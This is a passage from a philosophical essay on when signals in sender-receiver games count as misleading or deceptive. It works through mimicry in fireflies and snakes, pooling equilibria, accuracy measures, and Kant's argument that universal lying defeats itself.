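Martínez's main example is the centre of the line, where each party's result is midway between its best and worst on the line. There, terrestrial females go to the beach 70 per cent of the time and to dry land otherwise. Amphibious females go to the beach 30 per cent of the time and to the water otherwise. Aquatic females always go to the water.

This code can use a separate signal for each act. The signal for the beach, M3, then moves the male's probabilities to (0.7, 0.3, 0). When an amphibious female sends it, the probability he assigns to her true type falls from 0.33 to 0.3. She also does better, and he does worse, than if he knew her type, so M3 is deceptive on Skyrms's account.

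Martínez finds it awkward to say that the female manipulates the male under an arrangement designed to treat them equally. He argues that any manipulation by the female must be offset by equal manipulation by the male, because the male can also manipulate, by granting or refusing acts. The male's ideal code is also an equilibrium, and it mirrors the pooling system. Either the male manipulates the female under his ideal code, or neither manipulates the other under either system.

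That is a good argument against the word "manipulate", and Martínez says he does not mean to contest Skyrms's definition of deception. It is a weaker argument about misleading. As he notes, when an amphibious female sends M3, it also makes the male's probabilities less accurate on all three standard measures, so she does more than withhold her type. This happens because of the uneven split between 70 and 30 per cent, which comes from minimizing the rate. If both types went to the beach half the time, the average payoffs would be the same and the rate would rise only from 0.74 to 0.79 bits. M3 would then leave the male at (1/2, 1/2, 0) and would not count as misleading by the accuracy criterion.

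The parties can also run the same code without any misleading signals. Martínez mentions that one can always split a code in a second way, so that the receiver does all the mixing. Each type of female then sends her own signal, and the male still takes a female he knows is terrestrial to the beach 70 per cent of the time. The probability of each act in each state stays the same, so the payoffs, the distortions and the rate do not change. But the male now always knows the female's type, so he gives up some of his payoff knowingly.

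Whether a code is fair therefore doesn't determine whether its signals mislead, because the same fair code can be misleading or not. Neither version would last without some further agreement. In the first, terrestrial and amphibious females would do better to send M3 every time, and in the second, the male would do better never to go to the beach. Martínez acknowledges that only the two ends of the line can be reached at equilibrium.

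### Can a word in a shared code be deceptive?

In the LessWrong post *Comment on 'Deception as Cooperation'*, Davis draws a more radical conclusion from Martínez's analysis. If a signal is only a codeword in a code that both parties maintain, calling it deceptive is like saying that a word in a language can be wrong. Davis imagines a public health agency that advises people against buying face masks during a pandemic, because panic buying would leave doctors without any. Someone who expects the agency to tell the truth about avoiding disease will find this dishonest. But if signals are just a way to connect states with acts, the agency is simply choosing the connection with the best results.

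Davis accepts this conclusion, with the reservation that, whether or not we call it lying, we can still distinguish maps that reflect what matters for a decision from "maps optimized to control other agents' decisions".

The replies to the post mostly defend the ordinary notion of deception. One commenter argues that the agency would lose credibility, and so lose influence over how people respond to its next announcement. Its plan therefore looks good only in a model that leaves out these later effects. On this view, lying is what provokes others to withhold cooperation in later rounds. Another commenter holds that deception is recognizable by its contrast with honest use. Most speakers use a code in a way that helps listeners who take them at their word, and deceivers exploit this practice. Listeners then have to tolerate being misled, trust everyone less, or work to filter out the deceivers.

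These replies work for the masks, where the agency's advice conflicts with what it knows, but not for the pooling system. Every terrestrial and amphibious female sends M1, so there is no majority of more honest senders for anyone to exploit. A male who learned exactly how the females use M1 would have no reason to trust it less, since his best response already takes their strategy into account.

Davis's distinction between maps does not settle the matter either, because M1 under pooling fits both descriptions. The signal is accurate as far as it goes, and the females gain by dividing the types in the way that brings the male to the beach. The distinction is about why a map was drawn, and a map drawn for selfish reasons can still leave its reader better informed.

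### The prior or the whole truth

Much of this dispute depends on whether the receiver's probabilities are compared with the prior or with the whole truth. When an amphibious female sends M1 under pooling, the male gains 0.58 bits on the logarithmic measure relative to the prior, but he is still 1 bit short of the whole truth. Fallis and Lewis use the prior. Skyrms's criterion does too, though it applies to each state separately. But the complaint that accurate knowledge would have led the male elsewhere depends on the comparison with the whole truth.

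If falling short of the whole truth were enough to mislead, every signal that leaves the state in doubt would be misleading, and the sender in the bottleneck game could not avoid sending one. The sender would also mislead at least some of the time in every equilibrium of the standard economic model of cheap talk. Sobel notes that no equilibrium of that model has the sender always telling the whole truth, but that in every equilibrium the sender can tell the truth by reporting a range of values that contains the actual one. Sobel describes such a report as true but not the whole truth, and declines to call it a "lie of omission".

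A signal can also be compared with what the sender could have conveyed by sending a different one. This baseline lies between the prior and the whole truth, and Sobel's own definition of deception relies on it. It fits the word "withhold" well, since nobody can withhold what they have no means of giving. But it reflects the sender's conduct more than the receiver's position, because whether a signal counts as misleading can depend on another signal that nobody sends.

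The hidden newspaper requires another comparison, with what the reader would have known if nobody had interfered. They would have learned about the earthquake, so hiding the newspaper leaves them worse informed than they would have been, though no worse informed than they were before. Sender-receiver games can't represent this difference because the sender is the receiver's only source of information, and without the sender the receiver would be left with the prior. This is a reason to use the prior as the comparison in these games, but not a reason to think it is always the right one outside them.

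Withholding information may also be harmful even when it does not mislead. Schauer and Zeckhauser point out that American securities law penalizes "material" omissions, which holds sellers to a standard closer to the whole truth. A legislature could impose the same duty on sellers of damp houses, even in a market where silence misleads no one because no seller ever mentions damp.

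## Whether a mimic's signal misleads a receiver who allows for mimics

Under pooling, a male who meets an amphibious female still gets 8 of a possible 10 on the beach. But a signal that changes the probabilities in the same way can also get the receiver killed. Male *Photinus* fireflies flash as they fly, and receptive females of their own species flash back. Predatory females of another genus, *Photuris*, copy this reply and eat the males that come down to it. El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt (2009), in *Firefly Femmes Fatales*, describe these predators as specialists in mimicking the mating signals of other species.

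Skyrms assumed that readers would call the mimic's flash deception. Fallis and Lewis agreed that it seems deceptive, but at first they concluded that it does not even mislead a male who allows for mimics, meaning one whose probabilities reflect how often mimics flash.

### The flash and the empty cup

Suppose that when a male flashes over a patch of grass, there is no female there 90 per cent of the time, a *Photinus* female 8 per cent of the time and a *Photuris* female 2 per cent of the time. Females of both kinds always answer, and nothing else does. The probability of an answering flash is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, and the answer changes the probabilities of no female, *Photinus* and *Photuris* from (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to (0, 0.8, 0.2). Flying down is still worthwhile for the male if his loss from dying is less than four times his gain from mating.

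If the female is a *Photuris*, the flash has made the true state ten times more probable. The male's probabilities are now more accurate on all three standard measures. The flash has therefore not misled him by the accuracy criterion, but it has by Skyrms's criterion, because it has also made a false state, that the female is a *Photinus*, ten times more probable.

Fallis and Lewis compare the flash to the empty cup in the shell game. Both rule out one false state and leave the ratio between the probabilities of the other two unchanged. Skyrms also noticed this about the flash, and remarked that the flash is true if it means only that its sender is of a kind that sends it.

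Fallis and Lewis say they have to accept their conclusion, though it is unwelcome, and they consider two ways of avoiding it. The first is to say that a signal can mislead without making the probabilities less accurate, but then the empty cup might also mislead. The second is to say that deception doesn't require misleading someone, only keeping them from becoming better informed. They reject the second option for the reasons they give about withholding information, and call the predator "sneaky" rather than deceptive.

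### When mates are common

The conclusion depends on how common the females are. Suppose a *Photinus* female is there 49 per cent of the time, a *Photuris* female is still there 2 per cent of the time, and nobody is there the other 49 per cent. The flash then lowers the probability that nobody is there from 0.49 to 0. It raises the probability of a *Photinus* female from 0.49 to 0.96 and that of a *Photuris* female from 0.02 to 0.04. The table gives the male's inaccuracy before and after the flash when the sender is a *Photuris*.

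| Probabilities before the flash | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 5.64 to 2.32, better | 1.78 to 1.28, better | 0.98 to 0.76, better |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 5.64 to 4.67, better | 1.44 to 1.85, worse | 0.97 to 0.96, better |

In the second case, the flash misleads by the Brier measure but not by the other two. If *Photuris* females remain present 2 per cent of the time, the flash worsens the Brier score whenever *Photinus* females are present more than about 18 per cent of the time. Anyone who rejects the Brier measure because it can penalize ruling out a falsehood will reject this result too. But the flash raises the male's confidence that he has found a mate from 50 to 96 per cent, when he has found a predator that will kill him.

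A commenter on the online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives an example in which 49 per cent of people are good and truthful, 49 per cent are evil and truthful, and 2 per cent are evil liars. You ask a stranger, "Are you good?", and the stranger says yes. This answer doubles the probability that the stranger is an evil liar, but reduces the probability that the stranger is evil from 51 to 4 per cent. The commenter argues that the second change is often the one that matters, and that the lie has had its intended effect. Another commenter replies that if evil people were strategic, they would all lie. Hearing "yes" would then leave the probabilities at 49 and 51 per cent and mislead nobody, so the liars depend on other evil people being honest.

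The example works by merging two states, "evil and truthful" and "evil liar". In the firefly case, if the male's question is whether a mate is waiting, "no female" and "*Photuris*" can be merged into "no mate". The flash lowers the probability of "no mate" from 0.92 to 0.2, so a *Photuris* flash misleads him about whether there is a mate, on every measure. The same flash informs him about whether there is a predator, because it raises the probability of the right answer from 0.02 to 0.2.

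The logarithmic measure doesn't help here, because its result stays the same when false states are merged with each other, but this merger joins the true state to a false one. The male's payoffs don't justify the merger either, since an empty patch of grass wastes his time and a *Photuris* kills him. A list of three states suits his decision better, and on that list the logarithmic measure never counts the flash as misleading if every *Photuris* flashes.

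### The value of flying down

Another comment on the essay argues that looking only at the true state's probability is a mistake, because receivers act on all their probabilities. The flash correctly raises the probability of a predator and wrongly raises that of a mate, and the second change attracts the male prey. The predator's choice of signal supports this, since any signal that mates don't use would have told the male more about the predator but would not have attracted him.

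In the commenter's example, a seeker is looking for an object that is equally likely to be in the north, east, south or west. Two-thirds of witnesses want to help, and the rest want to hinder. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says it is in the south. If hostile witnesses always name the opposite direction, the statement raises the probability of north from 1/4 to 1/3 and that of south from 1/4 to 2/3, so the seeker heads south, directly away from the object.

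The witness has made the seeker's probabilities more accurate by the logarithmic measure, but the Brier score worsens from 0.75 to 0.89 and the spherical score from 0.50 to 0.55. Outdated probabilities can't explain the result, because the seeker fully allows for hostile witnesses. Nor can an unusual prior, because all four directions start out equally probable.

The comment also suggests a different test, under which a signal misleads if it moves the receiver's estimate of an act's payoff in the wrong direction. Suppose that the payoffs to a male firefly are 10 for mating, −20 for death and −1 for a wasted flight. With the original frequencies, he should value flying down at −0.5 before the flash and at 4 after it. If a *Photuris* is waiting, the actual payoff is −20, so the flash has moved his estimate further from the truth.

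This test separates the firefly from the pooling system when it is applied to the act that the receiver chooses. The pooled signal raises the male's estimated payoff for the beach from 5.3 to 8, which is what he gets. But the test fails in the bottleneck game, where M1 raises the receiver's estimated payoff for A1 from 3.7 to 5.5, while the actual payoff in S2 is 4. Under the test, the sender misleads the receiver even though they have the same interests and the sender uses the best available code.

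### Present and outdated probabilities

These calculations all assume that the male's probabilities match how females behave now. The first *Photuris* to copy the flash met males whose ancestors had known only honest flashes. For these males, the flash moved the probabilities to (0, 1, 0), so the probability of the true state fell from 0.02 to zero. Fallis and Lewis agree that the flash was misleading then. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* describes the same case with invented species, and asks whether the flash stops being deceptive once the prey have "priced in" the predators.

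If the probabilities track the senders' current behaviour, the flash soon stops misleading as mimics become more common. A signal raises the probability of a state if senders use it more often in that state than they do on average. Suppose a fraction w of *Photuris* females copy the flash. With the original frequencies, the overall probability of a flash is 0.08 + 0.02w, which is less than w once w passes about 8 per cent. Above that threshold, the flash raises the probability that the sender is a *Photuris* female, so it no longer misleads by the logarithmic measure. The thresholds are about 9 per cent for the spherical measure and 24 per cent for the Brier measure. Males still come down to the flash and die when w is above these thresholds.

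Fallis and Lewis's third game, their example of deception outside equilibrium, shows the same change more fully. In this game, amphibious females gradually adopt M1, the terrestrial females' signal, and the male keeps responding to M1 by going to dry land. As before, v is the probability that an amphibious female sends M1.

When an amphibious female sends M1, the logarithmic score worsens if v is below 0.5. The Brier score changes from 2/3 to 2/(1 + v)², so it worsens if v is below √3 − 1, or about 0.73. The spherical score worsens if v is below about 0.71.

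| v | Posterior of S1, S2 after M1 | Logarithmic | Spherical | Brier | Male's payoff in S2 after M1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.78, 0.22 | misleads | misleads | misleads | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.63, 0.38 | does not mislead | misleads | misleads | 0 |
| 0.72 | 0.58, 0.42 | does not mislead | does not mislead | misleads | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | does not mislead | does not mislead | does not mislead | 0 |

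Each time an amphibious female sends M1, the male gets 0. He would have got 2 if she had sent M2 or nothing, and 10 if he had known her type. He loses the same amount each time, but he loses it more often as v rises, which lowers his average payoff from 7.3 to 6.7. By the accuracy criterion, however, amphibious females mislead him only while they use M1 relatively rarely.

One could avoid this result by using the probabilities the male formed before amphibious females began to send M1. On receiving M1, he would still be certain that the female is terrestrial, so the signal would mislead him at every stage. This is a natural way to describe a person who hasn't noticed that others have changed their habits. A reader commenting on the essay expects most human communication to be far from equilibrium, so that people have not allowed for everyone's behaviour.

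It is harder to say which probabilities an insect has. In the third game, as Fallis and Lewis note, the male will not change his strategy even once he catches on. His behaviour therefore can't show whether he has caught on, and selection doesn't favour males that do. Likewise, a male firefly that flies to every flash would behave the same way with any sufficiently low estimate of the risk. Fallis and Lewis avoid the problem by using the response that the receiver ought to have in the long run. This makes the probabilities definite, but they then describe what someone could infer from the signal, whether or not the receiver infers it.

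*Problems for Predictive Information* (2020) finds a similar disagreement among theories of communication generally. Some theories define a signal by the information it carries and others by its influence on the receiver. The two kinds usually classify the same acts as communication, but describe deceptive signals differently in some natural systems that are not evolutionarily stable.

If a receiver's probabilities are outdated, they are the right ones for judging whether a signal misleads that receiver, because the signal then leads it to a false estimate. But this can't settle the firefly case. If mimicry has existed for long enough, the males' probabilities may match the current frequencies perfectly, and a *Photuris* female can still lure a male and eat him. Anyone who thinks the flash misleads even then needs a reason that doesn't depend on the males' probabilities being outdated.

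Birch's account of exploitation can also serve as an account of deception. The flash raises the probability that a mate is present, and males fly down to it only because they benefit when one is. This is true however common mimics become, as long as males keep coming. In the pooling system, by contrast, the male gets a payoff of 8 from choosing the beach with either type of female, so amphibious females give him as much reason to choose it as terrestrial ones do. The two signals change the probabilities in the same way, but only the predator relies on a response that other senders make worthwhile.

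### Fallis and Lewis's second answer

Fallis and Lewis changed their view in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021). They still hold that the receiver of a mimic's signal learns something true, that he is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic. But they now think the signal misleads and deceives him, and they explain how with a new account of propositional content in sender-receiver games. They also argue that earlier accounts of deception and of content give the wrong results for some signals.

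The revision undermines their earlier comparison with the shell game. They argued that the empty cup and the flash must get the same verdict because both shift the probabilities in the same way, but that follows only if the probabilities are all that matters. If content matters too, the verdicts can differ, because the flash is a signal whose content may be false, while the empty cup is only evidence.

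For a mimic's flash to mislead a receiver who allows for mimics, its content must be something closer to "*Photinus* female" than to "*Photinus* or *Photuris*", which is true whoever sends the flash. Functional content and Skyrms and Barrett's account both give this result, so the firefly case alone doesn't show which account is correct.

The revised view must also explain why false content misleads the firefly but not the experienced buyer in the bazaar, who expects every vendor to call every watch genuine. One difference is that the vendor's claim does not change the buyer's probabilities, while the flash raises the male's probability of a mate from 0.08 to 0.8. One could therefore say that a false signal misleads if it makes its content more probable. Under this rule, the flash misleads even a male who knows exactly how many predators copy it. The rule needs an independent account of content,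 and it does not cover true statements that mislead.

### Deception as a kind of mimicry

Artiga and Paternotte instead place the falsehood in the receiver's representational state. They define mimicry without requiring deception, though biologists often treat it as a kind of deception. On their definition, a trait mimics a model's trait if its function is to cause the same representational state in the receiver as the model's trait does, by being a partial copy of the model. The mimicry is deceptive if the trait's function is to cause a state whose content is false.

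The copy only has to be good enough for the receiver's senses. The spider-tailed viper's tail only roughly resembles a spider, but birds come to it. The representational state can also be very simple, as long as it is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. It doesn't have to involve concepts or beliefs. The flash of a *Photinus* female produces a state in a male firefly that represents a mate, and the function of the *Photuris* flash is to produce the same state when there is no mate.

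The definition also covers people. Artiga and Paternotte treat a lie as a partial copy of what an honest speaker would say. The lie's function, they say, comes from the liar's intentions and not from natural selection.

Not all mimicry is deceptive on this view. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant, so a predator that learns to avoid one avoids the other. The shared pattern hides which species the predator is looking at, but Artiga and Paternotte regard this as withholding part of the truth rather than deceiving. They drew this distinction in reply to critics of their earlier work, which had defined deception as causing a "misinformative state". Birch, and Fallis and Lewis, objected that if this meant raising the probability of any false state, the definition would include many signals that only leave open which state is true. For example, a monarch's pattern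 raises the probability that the butterfly is a viceroy, which is false.

The answer depends on what the receiver's state represents. If the predator's state represents "unpleasant food", both monarchs and viceroys make it true, but if it represented "monarch", every viceroy would make it false. Similarly, when a predator produces the flash, the male firefly's state is false if it represents "mate" and true if it represents "mate or predator". Artiga and Paternotte don't choose a theory of content, but they mention one that would help. In a simple version of that theory, a state represents whatever condition an internal mechanism has the function of registering. Males that fly to flashes have descendants because some flashes come from mates, so the state plausibly represents a mate even after generations of mimicry.

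By the accuracy criterion, the mimic firefly's flash misleads at first and stops misleading once mimics become common enough. Artiga and Paternotte's view gives almost the opposite history. The first accidental copy already causes a false representation, but deception begins only when the copying has acquired the function of causing such representations.

A difficulty arises when the receiver's state is a matter of degree. Artiga and Paternotte suggest in a note that it may be enough for a signal to raise the probability of a false representational state, since a false forecast may only make someone more confident of rain. If so, they will need to say how to weigh a large rise in the probability of one false possibility against a small rise in the probability of the truth, which is the question the accuracy measures were meant to answer.

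### What game models leave out

Artiga and Paternotte argue that sender-receiver games lead philosophers towards the wrong kind of definition of deception. The players in these models have payoffs and strategies but need not represent anything, so a theorist who defines deception in the model's terms must use costs, benefits, strategies or features of the signal. But Artiga and Paternotte think deception consists in making the receiver misrepresent the world, and the model usually contains nothing that corresponds to this.

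The third game supports part of this objection. Its payoffs and strategies determine that the male goes to dry land, but not whether he believes the female is terrestrial or merely bets that she is. The posteriors do not determine this either, because they come from the females' behaviour.

Artiga and Paternotte acknowledge that theorists could add the receiver's representations to the model, but they expect this to be difficult. They also think game theory complements their own view, because it can show how deceptive signals spread and may supply the missing account of content.

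If bacteria can communicate without representing anything, it is unclear why they could not also deceive one another. Artiga and Paternotte give two replies. Bacteria may have some minimal form of cognition, in which case the definition can include them. If they do not, their behaviour only resembles deception in features such as a benefit to the sender and harm to the receiver. Accepting the second reply means giving up the generality that made Skyrms's framework attractive.

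### Mimics without models

A mimic doesn't always live alongside its model. In the eastern United States, the harmless scarlet kingsnake and scarlet snake apparently imitate the venomous eastern coral snake. According to *Is the future already here?*, both mimics live well beyond the coral snake's current range. *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes* finds that mimics and coral snakes generally match in space and time, as theory predicts, but that there are more mimics than expected both inside and outside the coral snakes' range.

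Suppose 1 per cent of the snakes in an area are coral snakes, 9 per cent are harmless ringed mimics and 90 per cent are harmless plain snakes. Seeing rings moves a predator's probabilities for the three types from (0.01, 0.09, 0.90) to (0.1, 0.9, 0). When the snake is a mimic, the true state becomes ten times more probable, as it does for the firefly. But if the predator distinguishes only "venomous" and "harmless", the probability of the true state, "harmless", falls from 0.99 to 0.90. A comment on *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* calls snake mimicry a simple case of moving the probabilities in the wrong direction. That is right only when the predator uses the two-state list.

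When there are nine mimics to every model, a predator should still avoid ringed snakes if the harm from a bite is more than nine times the value of a meal. That ratio is plausible. The coral snake study cites an early experiment with starlings and mealworms laced with bitter quinine, which suggested that mimics can benefit even when they outnumber models by that much.

If the coral snakes disappeared and nothing else changed, rings would be a perfect sign of a harmless snake by present frequencies. Suppose a hawk still avoids a ringed snake because its ancestors met coral snakes. The accuracy criterion, applied to present frequencies, implies that the rings have given the hawk perfectly accurate information. This is much harder to accept than the original verdict about fireflies, because the hawk has not allowed for mimics at all. Its error is better described as relying on outdated probabilities,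 or as falsely representing the snake as venomous.

Mimics live outside the coral snake's range, but that alone does not show that they fool any predators there. Artiga and Paternotte list several ways mimicry can persist without a model, including gene flow (the spread of genes from one population to another) and changes in the species' ranges. If mimics keep arriving from places where coral snakes live, the rings could persist even where predators ignore them. The rings would then mislead nobody on any of these views, though their function may still be to mislead.

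Some mimics have no specific model. The caterpillar of the moth *Hemeroplanes triptolemus* looks like a snake, but not like any particular species. Australian orchids of the genus *Diuris* resemble a group of yellow and brown pea flowers. Similarly, a liar can say a sentence that no one has said before. Artiga and Paternotte therefore allow the model to be a type with no actual instances.

Umeh, Sydenham and Patten (2026), in *Do Mimic Hoverflies Spatially Match Their Bumblebee Models?*, asked whether a mimic tracks one model or a wider community of defended insects. They compared the distributions of three forms of a Norwegian hoverfly with those of three groups of bumblebees, and found that all three forms overlapped with the bumblebee groups. If a mimic depends on a wider community, counting only its closest model would understate how often its appearance is a true warning, and the receiver's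 probabilities would be wrong.

### Deception without a signal

A stick insect looks like a twig whatever the state of the world, and twigs are not trying to communicate. Artiga and Paternotte take this as a further reason not to define deception in terms of signals. They report that Fallis and Lewis reply by treating twigs as "degenerate senders" with constant interests, so that a game can represent the case. In that game, a bird that sees a twig shape has to allow for two kinds of sender, as the male firefly does.

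In *We Should Move on from Signalling-Based Analyses of Biological Deception*, Krstić (2023) argues that signal-based analyses cannot explain cases where the deceiver sends no signal, and that general accounts of deception should stop using those analyses. Krstić considers two alternatives. One defines deception as a kind of manipulation, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of manipulation. Krstić therefore prefers the other, a functional analysis, on which a state is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead and it does mislead. *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025) extends this approach to people who deceive themselves.

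The second half of Krstić's definition excludes the ringed snake whose predators have learned to ignore it. But the definition doesn't say what "mislead" means, so replacing signals with functions doesn't settle whether a *Photuris* misleads a male who allows for mimics. If misleading means making his probabilities less accurate, an established mimic may not mislead him, and her flash would then not be deceptive, however many males it had brought her. If it means producing a false representation of a mate, she does mislead him.

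## Whether every signal can be misleading

A *Photuris* female can lure males only because other females send the same flash honestly. Immanuel Kant thought that lying depends on honesty in a similar way. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that a rule of lying whenever it was to one's advantage would defeat itself if everyone followed it. One of his examples is a person who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that they can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and nobody could get a loan by making one.

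Skyrms claims to have refuted Kant with an equilibrium in which every signal deceives the receiver. Whether every signal in that equilibrium is deceptive depends on which criterion of misleading is right.

### False promises

A small model supports Kant about loans. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people who ask for a loan will repay it, and that a lender should lend only if the probability of repayment is at least 80 per cent. Everyone who will repay promises to do so, and so does a fraction g of the others. Given a promise, the probability of repayment is

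0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4g),

which falls below 80 per cent once g passes 3/8. But a false promise costs nothing, so as long as promises bring loans, everyone who won't repay has a reason to make one. When they all do, a promise leaves the probability of repayment at 60 per cent, and lenders ignore it. By then promises mislead nobody, so universal lying isn't the same as universal misleading.

According to Fallis and Lewis, philosophers including Michael Ruse and Elliott Sober had already pointed out that universal deception involves no logical contradiction. Skyrms wanted to show that it can also be "evolutionarily consistent in the sense of being an equilibrium".

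### An equilibrium of half-truths

The pooling system of the three-state game comes close to the counterexample to Kant that Skyrms needs. M1 is deceptive on Skyrms's definition whenever a female sends it, but the male simply learns from M2 that she is aquatic. Skyrms's counterexample is a modified version of this game in which, as Fallis and Lewis describe it, every signal rules out a false state and so raises the probability of another false one.

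The following game is a new example that fits this description. The three states are equally probable, and each cell gives the sender's payoff first.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | A6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| S2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 | 10, 8 | 0, 0 |
| S3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 | 10, 8 |

The sender chooses with equal probability between M1 and M3 in S1, between M1 and M2 in S2, and between M2 and M3 in S3. After M1, the receiver assigns the states probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0), so A4 has an expected payoff of 8, A1 and A2 have 5, and the other acts have less. The receiver therefore responds to M1 with A4 and, by the same reasoning, to M2 with A5 and to M3 with A6. The sender gets 10 in every state, the highest payoff in the table, so neither party can gain by changing its strategy alone.

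By Skyrms's criterion, every signal misleads in every state, because it always raises the probability of a false state from 1/3 to 1/2. Every signal is also deceptive on Skyrms's definition, because it misleads the receiver and the sender gets 10 and the receiver 8, when they would get 2 and 10 if the receiver knew the state.

But every signal also raises the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 1/2. On the logarithmic measure, this is a gain of log2(3/2), or 0.585 bits, and the Brier and spherical scores improve too. By the accuracy criterion, no signal in this system ever misleads. The two criteria give opposite results for every signal, although the strategies, payoffs and probabilities are the same.

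### Fallis's answer to Skyrms

In *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, Fallis argues that the receiver in Skyrms's games is only less well informed than she could have been, not misled, so Kant would not have considered the games examples of deception. Fallis and Lewis agree, and add that the mixing system isn't universally deceptive either. They think some of its signals are deceptive, but not all, because an amphibious female who sends M2 gives the male good information about her type.

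In a review of Skyrms's book, Cedric Paternotte also finds the counterexample less damaging to Kant than it looks, because half-truths are not completely deceptive and Skyrms's definition of deception leaves out intention.

Fallis accepts that Skyrms has shown universal deception to be possible in Chisholm and Feehan's sense, which counts keeping someone from learning a truth as deception. But universal deception is easy to achieve in this sense. Fallis and Lewis illustrate this with a two-state game in which half the females are terrestrial and half are amphibious.

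| | A1 (dry land) | A2 (water) | A3 (beach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (terrestrial) | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| S2 (amphibious) | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

If every female sends the same signal, the male expects 5 from dry land, 5 from the water and 6 from the beach, so he goes to the beach. Every female then gets 12, the highest payoff in the table, so none has a reason to change. The male learns nothing about a female's type from her signal, though he would know it if each type had its own signal. If keeping him ignorant counts as deceiving him, the females deceive him every time. Kant has no reason to deny that this is possible. He expected much the same to happen to promises, with everyone making the same one and nobody learning anything from it.

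### Limits when the receiver's probabilities are up to date

If the receiver's probabilities match the sender's actual strategy, three limits apply to how much a signal can mislead. The derivations use standard mathematics but do not come from Skyrms or Fallis.

No signal can lower the probability of every state in which the sender uses it. After a signal M, all the probability lies on the states in which the sender uses M, so the posteriors of these states add up to 1. Their priors add up to at most 1, so if M lowered the probability of each state, the posteriors would add up to less than 1. On the logarithmic measure, then, any signal that misleads in some states does not mislead in at least one other.

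This still allows a signal to mislead most of the time. In the snake example, up to three calls in four can be false alarms before the monkeys would do better to ignore the calls. At that rate, each false alarm lowers the probability of the true state, "no snake", from 0.9 to 0.75. If snakes were rarer and more dangerous, a call could be worth heeding even if it was false 99 times in 100. The limit is therefore compatible with Martínez's claim that deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining information transfer.

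However, the worse a signal misleads, the less often it can do so. If M cuts the probabilities of some states to 1/k of their priors or less, the posteriors of those states add up to at most 1/k, because their priors add up to at most 1. This sum is the share of M's uses that occur in those states. A signal can therefore halve the probability of the true state in at most half of its uses, and cut it to a tenth in at most one use in ten.

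On a proper measure of accuracy, nobody expects another set of probabilities to be more accurate than their own. After M, the receiver therefore expects the posterior to be at least as accurate as the prior. This expectation weights each state by its posterior probability, which is also the proportion of M's uses in which that state occurs. So averaged over the occasions on which the sender uses it, M can't make the receiver less accurate on any proper measure.

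For the logarithmic measure, the average gain is the Kullback-Leibler distance that Skyrms uses to measure the quantity of information in a signal. To see that it is never negative, use the fact that the natural logarithm of x is never more than x − 1. For each state in which the sender uses M, this gives

P(Si | M) × ln [P(Si) / P(Si | M)] ≤ P(Si) − P(Si | M).

The right-hand sides sum to at most 1 − 1 = 0. The left-hand sides sum to the negative of the average gain, measured in natural logarithms, so the average gain is at least zero.

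No signal can therefore worsen the Brier or spherical score in every state in which the sender uses it, because it would then worsen the score on average. This argument only works for proper scores. The measure 1 − p, where p is the probability assigned to the true state, is not proper, and by that measure the snake call makes the monkeys less accurate on average.

The last limit is that listening to a signal M never lowers the payoff of a receiver who responds optimally, averaged over the occasions on which the sender uses M. Let A0 be the act that the receiver would choose without a signal. After M, the receiver can still choose A0, so it will choose another act only if that act's expected payoff given M is at least as high. Averaging over all the signals gives the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who makes the best use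 of it.

The table applies these results to the snake call with three false alarms for every true alarm. Gains in accuracy are reductions in inaccuracy. Gains in payoff are measured against what a monkey would get in the same state if it kept feeding.

| | Snake (1 call in 4) | No snake (3 calls in 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true state | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.90 to 0.75 | |
| Logarithmic gain | 1.32 | −0.26 | 0.13 |
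| Brier gain | 0.495 | −0.105 | 0.045 |
| Spherical gain | 0.206 | −0.045 | 0.018 |
| Payoff gain | 6 | −2 | 0 |

The average payoff gain is exactly zero because this is the highest rate of false alarms at which climbing is still a best response.

Good's theorem compares listening to a sender with ignoring that sender, so it doesn't rule out a receiver doing worse when senders become less honest. In the third game from Fallis and Lewis, the male does worse as amphibious females adopt the terrestrial females' signal, but he still averages 6.7, compared with 4.7 if he ignored the signals. The theorem also doesn't apply if the baseline is full knowledge. In the equilibrium of half-truths, the receiver always gets 2 less than it would with full knowledge, though its average payoff of 8 is well above the 5.3 it could expect without signals.

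### Receivers with outdated expectations

All three limits can fail if the receiver's expectations are out of date. Suppose that a British agent had secretly replaced the sexton in Boston and reversed the code, hanging two lanterns if the army came by land and one if it came by sea. Suppose also that Revere thought both routes equally likely beforehand. On seeing two lanterns, he would have become certain that the army was coming by sea when it was coming by land. Either signal would have lowered his probability for the true state from 1/2 to zero. He would always have defended the wrong route, whereas a guess would have been right half the time.

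Revere's probabilities would still have added up to 1 after each signal, but he would have assigned them to a state in which the agent never sent that signal. The proof that some uses of a signal must raise the probability of the true state would therefore not have applied, and the averages for accuracy and payoff would have used the wrong weights.

Here every signal is misleading by both Skyrms's criterion and the accuracy criterion, but only until the receiver notices the reversal. If Revere had noticed it, he could have inferred the route from the lanterns as reliably as before. The agent would then have done better to hang them at random, which would have left Revere's probabilities at 1/2 without misleading him.

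Outdated expectations can last much longer when mistakes do little harm. A hawk that avoids harmless ringed snakes after the coral snakes have died out loses only a meal each time. A swindler who keeps moving to new towns can also mislead everyone they meet, because no victim has time to learn. But the victims' trust must have a source, such as experience with more honest people.

### What remains of Kant's claim

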